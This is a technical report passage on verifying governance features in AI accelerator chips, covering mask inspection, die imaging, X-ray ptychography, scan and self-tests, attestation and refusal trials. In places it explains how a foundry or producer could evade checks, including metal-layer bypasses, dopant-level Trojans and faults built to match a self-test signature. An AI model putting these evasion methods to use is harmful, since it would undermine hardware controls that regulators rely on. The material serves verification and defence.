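After checking the data, the verifier has to check the physical masks. Mask makers can look for defects by comparing two copies of a die on the same mask, or by comparing the mask with the database file they wrote it from. Only the database method would work for a chip like the H100, because its 814-square-millimeter die takes up nearly all of the roughly 858 square millimeters that a mask can print in one exposure, leaving no room for a second copy. Comparing copies would also miss a deliberate change made in the data for both.

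In a database inspection, a machine scans the mask with light or an electron beam, compares the scan with an image calculated from the file, and flags differences above a set threshold. If the foundry wrote the mask from altered data and inspected it against the same data, the mask would pass. An inspector therefore needs to check the hash of the file on the inspection machine and see the threshold settings.

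Measuring the shapes on a mask accurately is probably not the main difficulty. Most masks carry the pattern at four times its final size, and *Metrology of EUV Masks by EUV-Scatterometry and Finite Element Analysis* (2010) found that line widths measured by an indirect optical method matched microscope measurements to about a nanometer. But that test used regular lines 140 and 540 nanometers wide, and a real mask has irregular shapes across its whole area.

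Finished masks go into sealed pods in an automated store. Each mask has an identifier, and the factory's software records which mask went into which machine for which batch of wafers. Masks pick up dirt and wear out, so the foundry cleans, re-inspects and sometimes replaces them, and it may keep duplicates of those it uses most. The "mask set" that a verifier approved is therefore a changing stock of several dozen masks and their copies, possibly at more than one plant, and the foundry controls the records that track them.

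### When the designer revises a few layers

An approval covers only the masks that the verifier examined, and designers often change some of them later. Nvidia did so with its Blackwell chip in 2024. According to heise online's *Blackwell*, chief executive Jensen Huang said a design flaw had lowered the yield (the share of chips that come out usable). According to Fierce Sensors, finance chief Colette Kress said Nvidia had changed the processor's mask to improve the yield, and Huang said no functional changes had been necessary. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had reportedly modified the top metal layers and the bumps, the small contacts that join the die to its package. Nvidia gave no details of the fix.

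Huang's statement is plausible, but a verifier could not accept it as evidence. A separate hash for each layer would show the verifier which layers had changed. If the transistor layers were unchanged, the gates of a security block would still be in place. But the metal layers hold the connections, so a revision to them could disconnect the block from the logic it guards or add a route around it. A bypass could also use the spare gates that designers scatter across a die so that they can fix faults later by changing only the wiring.

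An earlier approval is therefore much stronger evidence that the feature is present than that it is connected or that nothing bypasses it. The verifier would have to repeat the layout check and the search for bypass routes on the complete new design. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on the differences from the approved design, which for a true yield fix should be few and easy to explain.

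A foundry may also keep wafers with finished transistor layers and add the revised metal layers later, so a chip's production date is not enough to determine its version. Nvidia shipped customer samples of Blackwell in the same quarter that it reported the mask change. If those samples were made with the earlier masks, two versions of the chip were in circulation before volume production began.

### Can checking the masks replace checking the chips?

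One mask set prints every die of a product, so it seems wasteful to take chips apart. An inspector who has approved the several dozen masks has, on this view, approved millions of chips. The argument needs four premises:

1. The foundry made the masks from the approved data.
2. It used only those masks.
3. The processing of the wafers added no change of its own.
4. No later step disabled the feature.

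Mask inspection can show that the masks were made from the approved data. It requires either an inspector at the mask maker's site or an inspection machine of the verifier's own, but the work has a clear end. After that, the foundry has to call the inspectors back each time it replaces or revises a mask.

Showing that the foundry used no other masks is much harder, because a visit can't establish what the factory printed the week before. It requires inspectors, or cameras they trust, at the lithography machines whenever the machines are running. A complete mask set for a leading process costs tens of millions of dollars, which might deter a company from making a second one. But a producer changing only some wiring may need to replace just one or two masks. Even constant supervision would cover only the factories the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting and continuously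 monitoring chip factories as highly feasible, within a year. Their rating applies to monitoring in general, and it is less clear that inspectors would notice one substituted mask among thousands.

Most processing steps, such as heating or depositing a film, treat the whole wafer at once. To alter one circuit without altering its neighbors, the foundry would need a mask or a machine that writes directly onto the wafer, so inspectors could concentrate on those. But process settings also affect how well transistors work, and a random number generator may depend on properties that don't appear in any mask. Aarne and Petrie want factories that make guarantee processors to have systems designed to ensure, as far as possible, that the chips follow the standard design. They also want the oversight procedures published and outsiders rewarded for finding flaws in them.

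Mask checks provide no evidence about later steps, such as setting fuses and loading firmware. An inspector at the test site could watch some of these steps, but electrical tests on finished chips would give more direct evidence. Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips from each production line to randomly assigned test facilities, in tamper-evident packaging. A producer who had corrupted one facility could not be sure its chips would go there.

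The argument therefore works only with permanent inspectors in the factory, and even then chips would still need testing, though dies would not need imaging. Without inspectors, images of a few sampled dies are the main way to find out whether the foundry used the approved masks. The checks before fabrication are still worth doing because they provide a trustworthy layout to compare the images with. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford project on trust in chip production, similarly argues that no single technique protects well enough, and proposes the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

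### Hardening the layout against the foundry

A designer can also try to leave the foundry no room for changes. This could help a regulator who trusts the designer but not the foundry, as might happen when a US designer uses a factory abroad. To add a circuit to a finished layout, an attacker has to find empty space, attach the circuit to an important wire, and connect its parts. Defenders therefore fill the empty space and crowd the area around important wires. Trippel and colleagues measured how well these defenses worked in more than 60 layouts of three designs. Every defense left openings, sometimes thousands, and some defenses made little difference.

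Knechtel and colleagues then tested the idea against live opponents. Four competing teams, totaling 23 chip designers, used industry-grade software to harden layouts of cryptographic circuits on a 7-nanometer process. Three experts attacked the layouts, devising new Trojans and new ways to insert them as the defenses improved. Every hardened layout had to meet its timing targets and all manufacturing rules, so no team could win with a layout that would not work as a product. Even the highly optimized layouts still had at least some exploitable weaknesses.

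The circuits were far smaller than an AI chip, and the 7-nanometer process was an open research model rather than a foundry's own process. A larger chip would probably be harder to secure, since it has more space to fill and more wires to protect. There were also only three attackers, and a state could assign many more.

The contest was about adding circuitry, which is how a foundry might build a bypass. Crowding the layout would do little to stop a foundry from removing or disconnecting a governance feature, because neither requires empty space.

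## Taking chips apart and comparing them with the layout

Once a verifier has a layout it trusts, it can open finished chips and check whether they match it. This destroys the chips, so the verifier can examine only a sample. Baker and colleagues point out that the semiconductor industry already uses the basic techniques to find out why chips failed and to gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits.

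### Reaching the circuitry

Technicians first remove the die from its package, for example by dissolving the surrounding epoxy in strong acid. An AI chip's package usually holds several dies, and technicians must examine each one separately. They can then reach the circuitry from the front or the back.

Technicians who start from the front of a chip reach the wiring first. A modern processor has more than 15 layers of metal wires above its transistors, with the widest at the top and the finest at the bottom. Technicians photograph a layer, etch or polish it away, and repeat until they reach the transistors. This process, called delayering, records all the wiring, but a mistake in removing one layer ruins the images of the layer beneath, and technicians can't redo the work on the same die.

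Analysts working from the back of the chip remove the silicon that the transistors sit on, which is typically hundreds of micrometers thick. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for this. A mill quickly takes off most of the silicon, and slower polishing removes the scratches it leaves. A plasma then etches away the rest inside the microscope, while software estimates how much silicon remains so that the etching can stop at the transistors.

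This leaves one layer to photograph instead of dozens, but the surface has to be very even. The H100's die is nearly 3 centimeters across and its transistors are only tens of nanometers deep, so the polishing has to be accurate to a few parts in a million. Technicians could cut the die into smaller pieces, but they would lose the circuitry along the cuts.

An image from the back of a die shows the transistors and the small metal plugs, called vias, that connect them to the wires. This is enough to recognize most standard cells, and so to confirm that a security block's gates are present, but it does not show the upper wiring. If a producer left out the wire from the block to the logic it guards, images from the back would still match the layout. To confirm that the block is connected, the verifier has to delayer some dies from the front or find another way to see the wires.

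### From pictures to cells

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back at each pixel. A higher voltage sends the electrons deeper, more pixels show finer detail, and a longer pause on each pixel reduces noise (Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2020, *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*). Longer pauses also make imaging slower, and the paper cites earlier work in which high-quality images took more than 30 days. Wilson and colleagues therefore wrote software that can separate metal, silicon and vias in quick, noisy images.

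Each image covers a square perhaps 20 micrometers wide at the detail a current chip requires, so covering the H100's die would take about two million images. Software stitches the images together by matching their edges, and small errors shift or stretch parts of the combined picture. A trusted layout helps because it shows where every cell should be. Al Hasan and colleagues find each image's place in the layout from the microscope's recorded position and features in the image.

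The software next identifies the cells, which sit in rows of equal height. It finds the boundaries between neighboring cells, classifies each cell by its appearance, and compares the result with the cell at that position in the layout. This requires examples of what each type of cell looks like under the microscope. Al Hasan and colleagues propose using unused space on the die for a reference circuit that contains every type of cell in the library. Testers could check electrically that these cells work, and analysts could then use pictures of them to judge the rest of the chip.

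### A test on four chips

The most direct evidence on how well the comparison works comes from a March 2026 study by Dorschel and colleagues. They used images and layouts of four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer processes, that Puschner and colleagues had released with their 2023 study. Puschner's team had swapped one standard cell for another in a few places in each layout, so that it no longer matched the finished chip. The test was to find these swaps using images taken from the back of the chips.

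Dorschel and colleagues recount that the 2023 software found all the swaps on the three older processes but missed half of them at 28 nanometers. Nobody could tell whether it missed them because the pictures were too poor or because the cells were too similar. A verifier can fix the first problem with a better microscope, but not the second.

To separate the two, Dorschel and colleagues reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright dots. At 28 nanometers a simple brightness threshold no longer picked out the dots reliably, so they used a slower method that keeps only the spots that stand out from their surroundings over a wide range of brightness. They then built a clean model of each type of cell:

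1. The software picks 50 copies of the cell at random from the chip.
2. It shifts them until as many vias as possible line up.
3. It keeps only the vias that appear in most of the copies, which removes noise.
4. A person checks the result. Fewer than 10% of the models needed correcting.

To compare two types of cell, the software lines up their models and calculates the share of vias that match. In one example, 12 of 16 vias matched, for a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical. The researchers scored only pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, since a wider cell would not fit in the space and a cell with the same function would change nothing.

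The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. The look-alike opposites mentioned earlier are the pairs with a score of 1. The 28-nanometer library contained five of them, the 90 and 40-nanometer libraries one each, and the 65-nanometer library none. Because the models average out most of the noise, the researchers conclude that the problem comes mainly from the cells and that sharper pictures would not solve it.

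They then ran their software on the original swaps. It flags a cell only if another type fits the picture clearly better than the type in the layout.

| Process | Pairs with identical via patterns | Swaps found, 2023 method | Swaps found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
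| 40 nm | 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 5 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method missed none of the 24 swaps. It raised far fewer false alarms at 90 and 28 nanometers than the older method, which compares whole pictures of cells, and slightly more at 40. At 65 nanometers it failed badly because bright specks in the images looked like vias. The older method worked well on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

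However, Puschner's team had not chosen the swaps to be hard to see, so finding all 24 is little evidence that the method would catch a careful opponent. In a stricter test, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs of cells on each process and checked how often the software would notice if one cell in a pair replaced the other. At 28 nanometers, it missed most swaps within the five identical pairs and did much better on the other five. At 65 nanometers, where no pair is identical, it still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten pairs. Some changes to what a circuit does can therefore go undetected in images of this kind.

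At 28 nanometers, the whole analysis took one laptop about 24 hours, and a person spent another two to four hours reviewing the results. Preparing and photographing the samples takes most of the effort.

### Keeping confusable cells out of the design

Designers can largely avoid the problem by not using the cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to leave out all nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometers, and then laid out a small processor. It took up 0.013% more area, and its timing and power use worsened by less than 0.05%. The software could easily do without these cells because there are usually several ways to build the same logic.

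Excluding these cells from the design works even though the foundry still has them and could put one into a chip. No cell in the approved design would look like an excluded cell, so the comparison would flag it. Each cell library has to be examined only once to find the confusable pairs, using either images of a chip or the foundry's drawings. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design future libraries in which no two cells share a via pattern.

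A law or treaty could include such a rule at little cost, and a verifier could enforce it before fabrication by searching the layout for the banned cells. The rule would be most useful to a regulator that trusts the designer but not the foundry. A state that controls its own foundry could design other cells that look alike and are not banned. The cost figures come from one small design on one process and may not hold for an AI chip.

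### Changes that leave every shape in place

Foundries dope silicon by adding impurity atoms, whose type and amount determine how each transistor behaves. A change in doping can therefore alter a circuit without moving any wire, via or gate. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that such changes would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopes, high-resolution X-rays and his own infrared method.

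Dorschel and colleagues cite electron microscopy techniques that show differences in doping as differences in brightness, which could in principle distinguish some of the cells that looked identical in their study. They expect that getting images of even quality across a whole die would be expensive and difficult, and they recommend the technique as an additional step for designs that justify the cost.

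A verifier of a governance feature might be able to limit dopant-sensitive imaging to a few security blocks, especially their random number generators, instead of imaging the whole die. Inspecting the masks would also help, since a foundry normally needs a different mask to dope one small region differently from its neighbors.

### Inspecting without a layout

A state that imports chips may have no layout to compare them with. Its engineers then have to work out the circuit from images of the chip alone. They delayer the chip from the front, outline the wires and gates in the images of each layer, and follow the vias between layers. From this they rebuild the netlist, and then try to understand what the circuit does.

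Reconstructing a circuit without its layout takes much longer than comparing a chip with one. Al Hasan and colleagues say that a successful effort can take months and many chips. Mistakes also matter more because there is no layout to correct them against. Wilson and colleagues found the gate layer the hardest to process because noise made separate gates run together in the image, and a single false join can change the function of the whole reconstructed circuit. They would rather have their software mistakenly split one gate in two than merge two neighboring gates.

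If the software misreads one gate in a million, the reconstructed netlist of an AI chip with 20 billion gates would contain 20,000 errors, and engineers would have to distinguish each one from a deliberate change. At that rate, a security block of 9,000 gates would probably contain no errors. An importer without design files might therefore be able to confirm that a block follows a published specification, if somebody tells it where the block is. It could not realistically prove that no route bypasses the block.

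Images of several dies help to separate errors from real changes, because a change in the masks appears in the same place on every die made with them, while noise appears in different places on each.

### From 28 nanometers to current AI chips

Current AI chips use processes in the 3 to 5-nanometer class, several generations beyond the newest chip in the Dorschel study. These process names don't give the actual size of a chip's features. Transistor gates repeat about every 120 nanometers on a typical 28-nanometer process and about every 50 nanometers on a 5-nanometer process. A microscope therefore has to distinguish features less than half as wide, and an image of the same area needs about five times as many pixels.

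Electron microscopes produce highly detailed images of even the latest transistors, according to Huang. Dorschel and colleagues are more concerned about similarity between cells. They expect via patterns to become still more alike on advanced processes, because tighter packing leaves less room for variety, but they had only one library at 28 nanometers and none below it. They are optimistic that their method will carry over to these processes as long as vias remain visible and differ from cell to cell.

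Neither the Dorschel study nor the Al Hasan paper gives the time or cost of inspecting a 3 to 5-nanometer chip, so any figure drawn from them is an extrapolation. Al Hasan and colleagues set a goal of scanning a 22-nanometer chip measuring 4 by 4 millimeters in less than a day, which they said would be ten times faster than existing methods. At one day per 16 square millimeters, scanning the H100's 814 square millimeters would take about 51 days, or about 200 days if the pixels had to be half as wide.

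A direct calculation also gives long imaging times. With pixels 5 nanometers wide, enough to put a few across each via, one layer of the H100's die has about 33 trillion pixels. Wilson and colleagues' microscope spent 10 microseconds on each pixel, so the layer would take ten years at that pace. At a tenth of a microsecond per pixel, it would take 38 days, and the images would be much noisier. At an assumed $200 an hour for the microscope and its operator, those 38 days would cost about $180,000, several times the price of the chip. The upper wiring layers would take less time because their features are larger.

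### Looking at less of the chip

An inspector could save time by photographing only the governance feature. At the H100's average transistor density, one of Petrie's security blocks, with just under 40,000 transistors, would occupy a square about 20 micrometers on a side, roughly the area of one microscope image. Even at 10 microseconds per pixel, that image would take less than three minutes. Photographing a hundred of the chip's ten thousand blocks would take about five hours, plus the time to move between them.

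The blocks may be less compact than this. If designers follow Petrie's advice and mix them with the logic they guard, inspectors would have to photograph a larger area for each block. Inspectors also need to photograph the wiring from the block to that logic, to check that the block isn't a decoy. Technicians have to open and polish the die even if they photograph only a small part of it.

Al Hasan and colleagues suggest a similar way to save time on the whole die. The microscope first scans quickly at low resolution to find the places of interest, then photographs only those in detail. A verifier could add randomly chosen places. Photographing a random 0.1% of one layer of the H100, the share in the earlier example of 5,000 scattered changes, would take under four days at the slow setting.

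### Using more microscopes

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to speed up the work by doing it in parallel. Technicians could take as many copies of a chip as it has layers, strip each copy down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. They could also photograph several sampled chips at once, since they would need images of more than one chip anyway to remove noise. Finally, they could photograph different parts of a single layer at once by using many electron beams, or perhaps by slicing the chip at right angles to its surface.

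Using many beams at once would help most with a large die. A microscope with 100 beams, each as fast as the single beam in the earlier calculation, could photograph one layer of the H100 in about 9 hours instead of 38 days. Baker and colleagues mention machines with 260,000 beams each, but those write patterns onto masks rather than take pictures. They also warn that all three approaches cost much more, because they require more and better equipment and destroy more chips.

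Using one copy of the chip per layer has a further drawback, because inspectors see only one layer of each chip. Suppose 10% of a producer's chips have a bypass in one metal layer, and inspectors take 15 chips with 15 layers each. They have a 79% chance of seeing the bypass if they photograph every layer of every chip, but only a 10% chance if they photograph a different layer of each, because they then see the affected layer on only one chip. The approach is safe only if the verifier already knows that all the chips came from the same masks.

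### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show a chip's wiring without anyone removing it layer by layer. The sharpest method is ptychography, in which a very uniform X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping spots. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot, and a computer works out what structure would produce all the patterns. Researchers turn the sample to get a three-dimensional picture. The beam comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

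In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli describe how their team began with an Intel processor that cost about $50. They cut out a cylinder 10 micrometers wide, because the X-rays they used can get through only about 30 micrometers of a chip. For a second version, they tilted a flat chip in the beam and moved it sideways, so they no longer had to cut out a piece. They tested this on a 16-nanometer chip by planting a small error in the design file for the lowest wiring layer. When they compared the file with the X-ray image, the discrepancy was obvious. A verifier would make the same comparison, which covers the wires that images from the back of the die leave out.

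The scans took 30 hours for a square 300 micrometers on a side at a resolution of 500 nanometers, and 60 hours for an area 40 micrometers wide at 19 nanometers. The second scan is large enough to cover one security block, but not sharp enough to show the finest wires on a current AI chip.

A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which operates the synchrotron, has since reached a resolution of 4 nanometers. They found that the X-ray beam wobbled slightly, so they replaced long exposures with many short ones, which a computer sorted by beam position and added up. This let them image a commercial chip of the 7-nanometer generation down to its transistors. The team used an ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometers across out of the chip, according to the institute's *New X-ray world record*. The scan took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D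 maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory cut that to one hour.

A single security block would fill about 20 samples of that size, which would take a month to scan at the 2024 speed and less than a day at the hoped-for speed. Scanning the whole H100 die would take more than 4,000 years even at one hour per sample. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program called RAVEN that sought a tool able to image all the layers of a 10-nanometer-generation chip within weeks, far faster than any of the X-ray scans described here.

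| Work | Detail | What the researchers imaged | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scherrer Institute | 4 nm | Piece of a 7 nm chip, under 5 µm wide | 40 hours |
| Levi and Aeppli, fine scan | 19 nm | Area 40 µm wide | 60 hours |
| Levi and Aeppli, coarse scan | 500 nm | Square of 0.3 mm | 30 hours |
| *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT)* | 14 nm voxels | Piece of a 16 nm chip, 25 × 93 × 4 µm | 12.5 hours |
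| *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* | Enough for 160 nm features | About 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip | Just over 10 hours |

Better software could shorten the scans, but it might also hide the structures a verifier is looking for. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes scanning a piece of a 16-nanometer chip and using a neural network to double the sharpness of the X-ray images. The network was trained on pictures of similar circuits, so some of the fine detail came from what chips normally look like. A network of this kind might turn an unusual structure into an ordinary one. Because a verifier is looking for unusual structures, it should keep the unprocessed measurements.

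*BeST* (November 2026) presents a new way of reconstructing the picture from the scattered X-rays and tests it on a commercial 40-nanometer microcontroller. The picture is made of cubes (voxels) 8.8 nanometers wide, though its resolution may be coarser than that.

Before an X-ray scan, a thick die would have to be thinned from the back to let the X-rays through, as the microcontroller in the *BeST* experiment was. Nobody could normally sell the chip afterward, although the method is often called non-destructive because the scan itself removes nothing. Levi and Aeppli also mention that too much X-ray exposure can deform a chip. Few synchrotrons exist, so samples have to travel to one and back, and under a treaty both sides would have to watch them on the way.

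Ordinary laboratories can take X-ray images without a synchrotron, but the images are not yet sharp enough for current AI chips. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial machines typically resolve 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer. The paper describes using a better detector to see the 160-nanometer features of a chip made on a 130-nanometer process. It estimates that under two hours of data collection would have been enough, instead of the ten hours used. The finest wires on a current AI chip are roughly ten times narrower than those features.

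### Infrared pictures of whole chips

Infrared light gives much coarser pictures, but it works on a chip that is still in its package. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometers, and an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can detect some of that light. Huang shone infrared lamps at the backs of several chips and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layers, using exposures of several seconds. The method needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages for large processors do once the heat sink is off.

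Huang's sharpest picture has pixels 1.13 micrometers wide, about the limit for this light. Gates are smaller than that even on a 28-nanometer process, so the pictures can't show them individually. The pictures do show the chip's main blocks, and Huang says an inspector could measure a memory array to within a few rows or columns even on a process below 10 nanometers. Areas of logic appear as a texture that depends on how densely the wires run.

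Petrie's security block would cover a patch of about 18 by 18 pixels. If the producer left it out and the space stayed empty, the texture would probably look different. If other logic filled the space, the difference might be too small to notice. A swapped cell or a single missing wire would certainly not be visible.

Huang combines the pictures with self-tests built into the chip. A producer could add circuitry that passes a self-test without the real feature, but Huang proposes tests that would require this extra circuitry to be large. He estimates that on a 28-nanometer process it would alter several square micrometers, enough to change how that part of the chip reflects infrared light. Newer processes pack more circuitry into the same area, so the tests would have to be more demanding.

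A verifier could also use infrared pictures to link the chips it destroys to those it leaves intact. It could photograph a sampled chip before taking it apart, then compare that picture with pictures of other chips of the same model, at the factory or in a customer's data center. Covering the H100's die would take about 640 million pixels, or a few dozen photographs from an ordinary camera. A match would show only that the chips are alike down to about a micrometer, but a mismatch would give inspectors a reason to take the mismatched chip apart. Huang hopes that users will build databases of what chips should look like, which would help to reveal fakes and unannounced revisions.

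Some of the newest manufacturing processes, such as Intel's 18A, place the wires that supply power on the back of the die. These wires would block an infrared camera's view of the transistors from that side, and technicians would have to remove them before imaging the transistors from the back with an electron microscope.

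## What a chip's test responses prove

Electrical tests can reveal changes to a chip that don't show up in pictures. Two standard cells may look the same under a microscope but give opposite outputs, and a tester who applies the right input will see the difference. Testing also leaves the chip usable, so a verifier can test many more chips than it could take apart, and can test them with the settings and firmware that customers get. But testers see only a chip's outputs, and different circuits can give the same outputs.

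### Loading and reading a chip's internal state

Almost none of a chip's storage elements connect directly to the outside, so designers put a small switch in front of nearly every one. In normal operation, the switch passes on the result from the surrounding logic gates. In test mode, it passes on the value held by the neighboring storage element instead, which links the elements into a line called a scan chain. A tester can push bits in at one end and read them at the other.

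Take a toy usage counter with four storage elements. Three of them hold the remaining allowance, a number from 0 to 7, and the fourth holds a permission bit that lets the guarded logic run. At each clock tick, if the allowance is above zero, the gates lower it by one and set the permission bit to 1. If the allowance is zero, they set the bit to 0. A tester can check what happens at zero as follows:

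1. The tester switches the chip to test mode and shifts in four bits over four ticks, so that the allowance is 000 and the permission bit is 1.
2. The tester switches to normal mode for one tick. The gates compute the next state, and the storage elements capture it.
3. The tester switches back to test mode and shifts the four bits out, while shifting in the next test.
4. The tester compares the bits with the result that the netlist predicts, which is 000 and 0.

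If the permission bit comes out as 1, the chip keeps granting permission after the allowance has run out. This circuit's four storage elements have 16 possible states, so 16 such tests check it completely. The scan chain also saves a lot of time, because the tester can set the allowance to 1 instead of waiting for a real allowance of perhaps billions of operations to run down.

Larger pieces of logic can't be tested completely, since 100 inputs have about 10^30 combinations. Software therefore picks patterns that would expose common manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. These patterns are good at detecting missing parts of a known circuit, because a missing gate usually looks like a stuck wire. They are much worse at detecting added circuitry. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* points out that engineers generate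 the patterns from the original, clean netlist, so no pattern targets a gate that the netlist does not contain.

Testers usually reach the scan chains through a port called JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which developed it. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2022) describes the port's five signals: a clock, a mode selector, a reset, a data input and a data output. JTAG became the standard IEEE 1149.1 in 1990. It was originally designed for boundary scan, which reads and sets the values at a chip's contacts to test the wiring between chips on a circuit board. A later standard, IEEE 1687, covers access to instruments inside the chip, such as sensors and self-test controllers.

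A verifier could therefore use ordinary test equipment, but would depend on the producer's description of the circuitry behind the port. It can check part of that description by shifting in a marked pattern and counting the clock ticks until the pattern comes out. This gives the number of storage elements on the chain, which the verifier can compare with the netlist. The test does not detect storage elements that the producer left off the chain.

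### Self-test and its signature

Many chips also test themselves. In built-in self-test, a circuit on the chip generates patterns that look random but depend only on a starting value. The patterns go through the scan chains, and the responses go into a register of perhaps 32 bits. At each clock cycle, the register shifts its contents and combines them with the new response. The register's final value is the signature, and the chip passes if the signature equals the expected value stored in the chip.

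Random-looking patterns leave some faults untested. *Logic BIST* (2015) reports that on a processor called Leon3, the share of stuck wires the test could detect leveled off near 96% after 20,000 patterns. A random pattern has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of exposing a fault that appears only when 32 particular bits are all 1.

Compression adds a different risk, called aliasing, in which a wrong set of responses produces the right signature. A signature of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so a random error produces the correct one with a probability of about 2^−*k*. For 32 bits that is about one in 4.3 billion, which is enough protection against accidental defects such as dust and bad wires.

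The figure doesn't apply to deliberate changes, because it assumes that nobody chose the error to match the signature. Someone who knows the test patterns can simulate many possible changes and keep one that produces the right signature. *Two Countermeasures* estimates that this takes an average of 2^31 simulations, or about 2 billion, for a 32-bit signature. At an assumed million simulations a second, that would take about 36 minutes.

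The same paper gives a small example, a four-bit random number generator whose self-test uses eight patterns. The correct signature is 0101. If one of the four storage elements is fixed at 0, five of the eight responses are wrong, but the signature is still 0101. The altered generator passes the test, although its output is twice as easy to guess.

Becker (2013) presented a full-size version, based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. He altered the doping of some transistors so that each 128-bit number depended on only 32 random bits. The generator still passed the US standards agency's statistical tests for randomness, and its self-test still produced the correct checksum. Most comparisons of chip images with the layout would also miss the change. The same weakness in the random numbers would let a chip's owner reuse old licenses for Petrie's blocks.

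A verifier could catch this weakness by looking for repeated numbers. If a generator can produce only 2^32 different numbers, a collection of 200,000 has about a 99% chance of containing a repeat, whereas a sound 128-bit generator would practically never repeat. A chip with 10,000 blocks would supply 200,000 numbers in 20 restarts, if all the blocks share the same weak design. The method becomes impractical against a milder weakening, since with 64 random bits a verifier would need about 5 billion numbers for an even chance of a repeat.

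The verifier can keep the test patterns secret until the chip has been made. *Two Countermeasures* proposes two ways to do this. In one, the user or a trusted third party writes a key into the chip after manufacture, and the key determines the starting value. In the other, a remote server sends each chip a fresh starting value and verifies the signature. The remote version suits a verifier better because the chip no longer stores the expected answer or checks whether it has passed. The verifier would pick the starting value on the day of the test and find the correct signature by simulating the approved netlist.

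When the test patterns are unpredictable, a change that alters the responses has about a 2^−32 chance of escaping detection in each run. But the test cannot detect a change that the patterns never trigger. If a bypass activates only on one particular 64-bit value, 20,000 random patterns have about one chance in 10^15 of including it.

### Attestation as a signed reply

In attestation, the verifier sends the chip a new random number. As the chip starts up, it computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware it loads. It combines the measurements with the random number and signs the result with a private key. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which the producer has usually certified, and compares the measurements with the expected ones.

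A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed the reply after the verifier chose the number. If the key has never left the chip, the reply came from that chip. The process takes well under a second and works over a network, so a verifier could run it on every chip in a data center.

The signature does not show that the circuitry around the key matches the design. The signing circuit receives hashes and cannot examine gates. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes an open design for a security block called Caliptra, which can sign on behalf of other parts of a chip. Caliptra's specification explicitly leaves out how chipmakers integrate the block into the silicon. If a producer built two chips with the same Caliptra block and disconnected the licensing circuit in one of them, both would return valid signatures.

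The verifier also has to consider where the key came from, because a producer that generates the keys can keep copies and use them in other devices. Baker and colleagues list key generation and the designer's usual authority to sign firmware updates among the problems that arise when the verifier does not trust the designer. They say the verifier would need a way to revoke keys. The expected measurements also normally come from the designer, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides produce them together by emulating a compliant start-up on equipment that keeps each side's secrets from the other.

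Shavit writes that people with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware. He adds that most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, so inspectors could check a sample of chips for damage. That would help against owners who tamper with chips after the sale, but not against a producer who built the chip wrongly.

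### From a right answer to a working feature

A verifier who gets a right answer wants to conclude that the chip contains the working feature. The inference needs three premises:

1. Only the specified circuit could have given the answer.
2. The chip behaves in use as it did in the test.
3. The chip computed the answer itself, during the test.

Correct test responses don't prove that a chip contains the specified circuit, because any equivalent circuit gives the same responses. This matters little if the verifier only wants to know whether the feature works, but it is a problem when the rule also requires resistance to tampering, as with the redundant usage counters in Petrie's blocks.

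The main worry is a small circuit that gives the right answers in the test and does nothing else. Huang notes that a few gates can get around some simple schemes for locking a chip's logic. He pairs infrared images with self-tests whose results depend on data left over from normal operation. This forces a fake to be large, because it would need at least one extra storage element for every bit of that data.

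License checks are harder to fake. If the verifier sends valid and forged licenses in random order, a circuit that sorts them correctly has to compute the signature check. A producer could still build one real checker that answers for all ten thousand blocks, but timing would expose this. If one check takes a millisecond and the verifier sends every block a different license at once, ten thousand separate checkers will finish in about a millisecond, while a single shared checker will need ten seconds. Even a block that answers every challenge correctly may be a decoy that controls nothing.

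Scan tests and self-tests put the chip in test mode, so they are little evidence that it behaves the same way in use. Testers also have to try the chip in its ordinary mode, with the customer's settings and firmware and the programs that customers run.

The most informative test of this kind is a refusal trial, in which testers create conditions under which the chip should not work. Nobody is publicly known to have run one on an AI chip's governance feature. For one of Petrie's blocks, a set of trials might look like this:

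| What the testers supply | What should happen | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A valid license | The program runs correctly | The chip is faulty, so its refusals prove nothing |
| No license | The results are wrong, or the program stops | The block is missing, disconnected or bypassed |
| A license with one bit changed | Same as no license | The block does not check signatures properly |
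| A license for an earlier random number | Same as no license | Owners can reuse old licenses |
| A license for half the operations that the program needs | The program fails halfway | The counter does not count properly |

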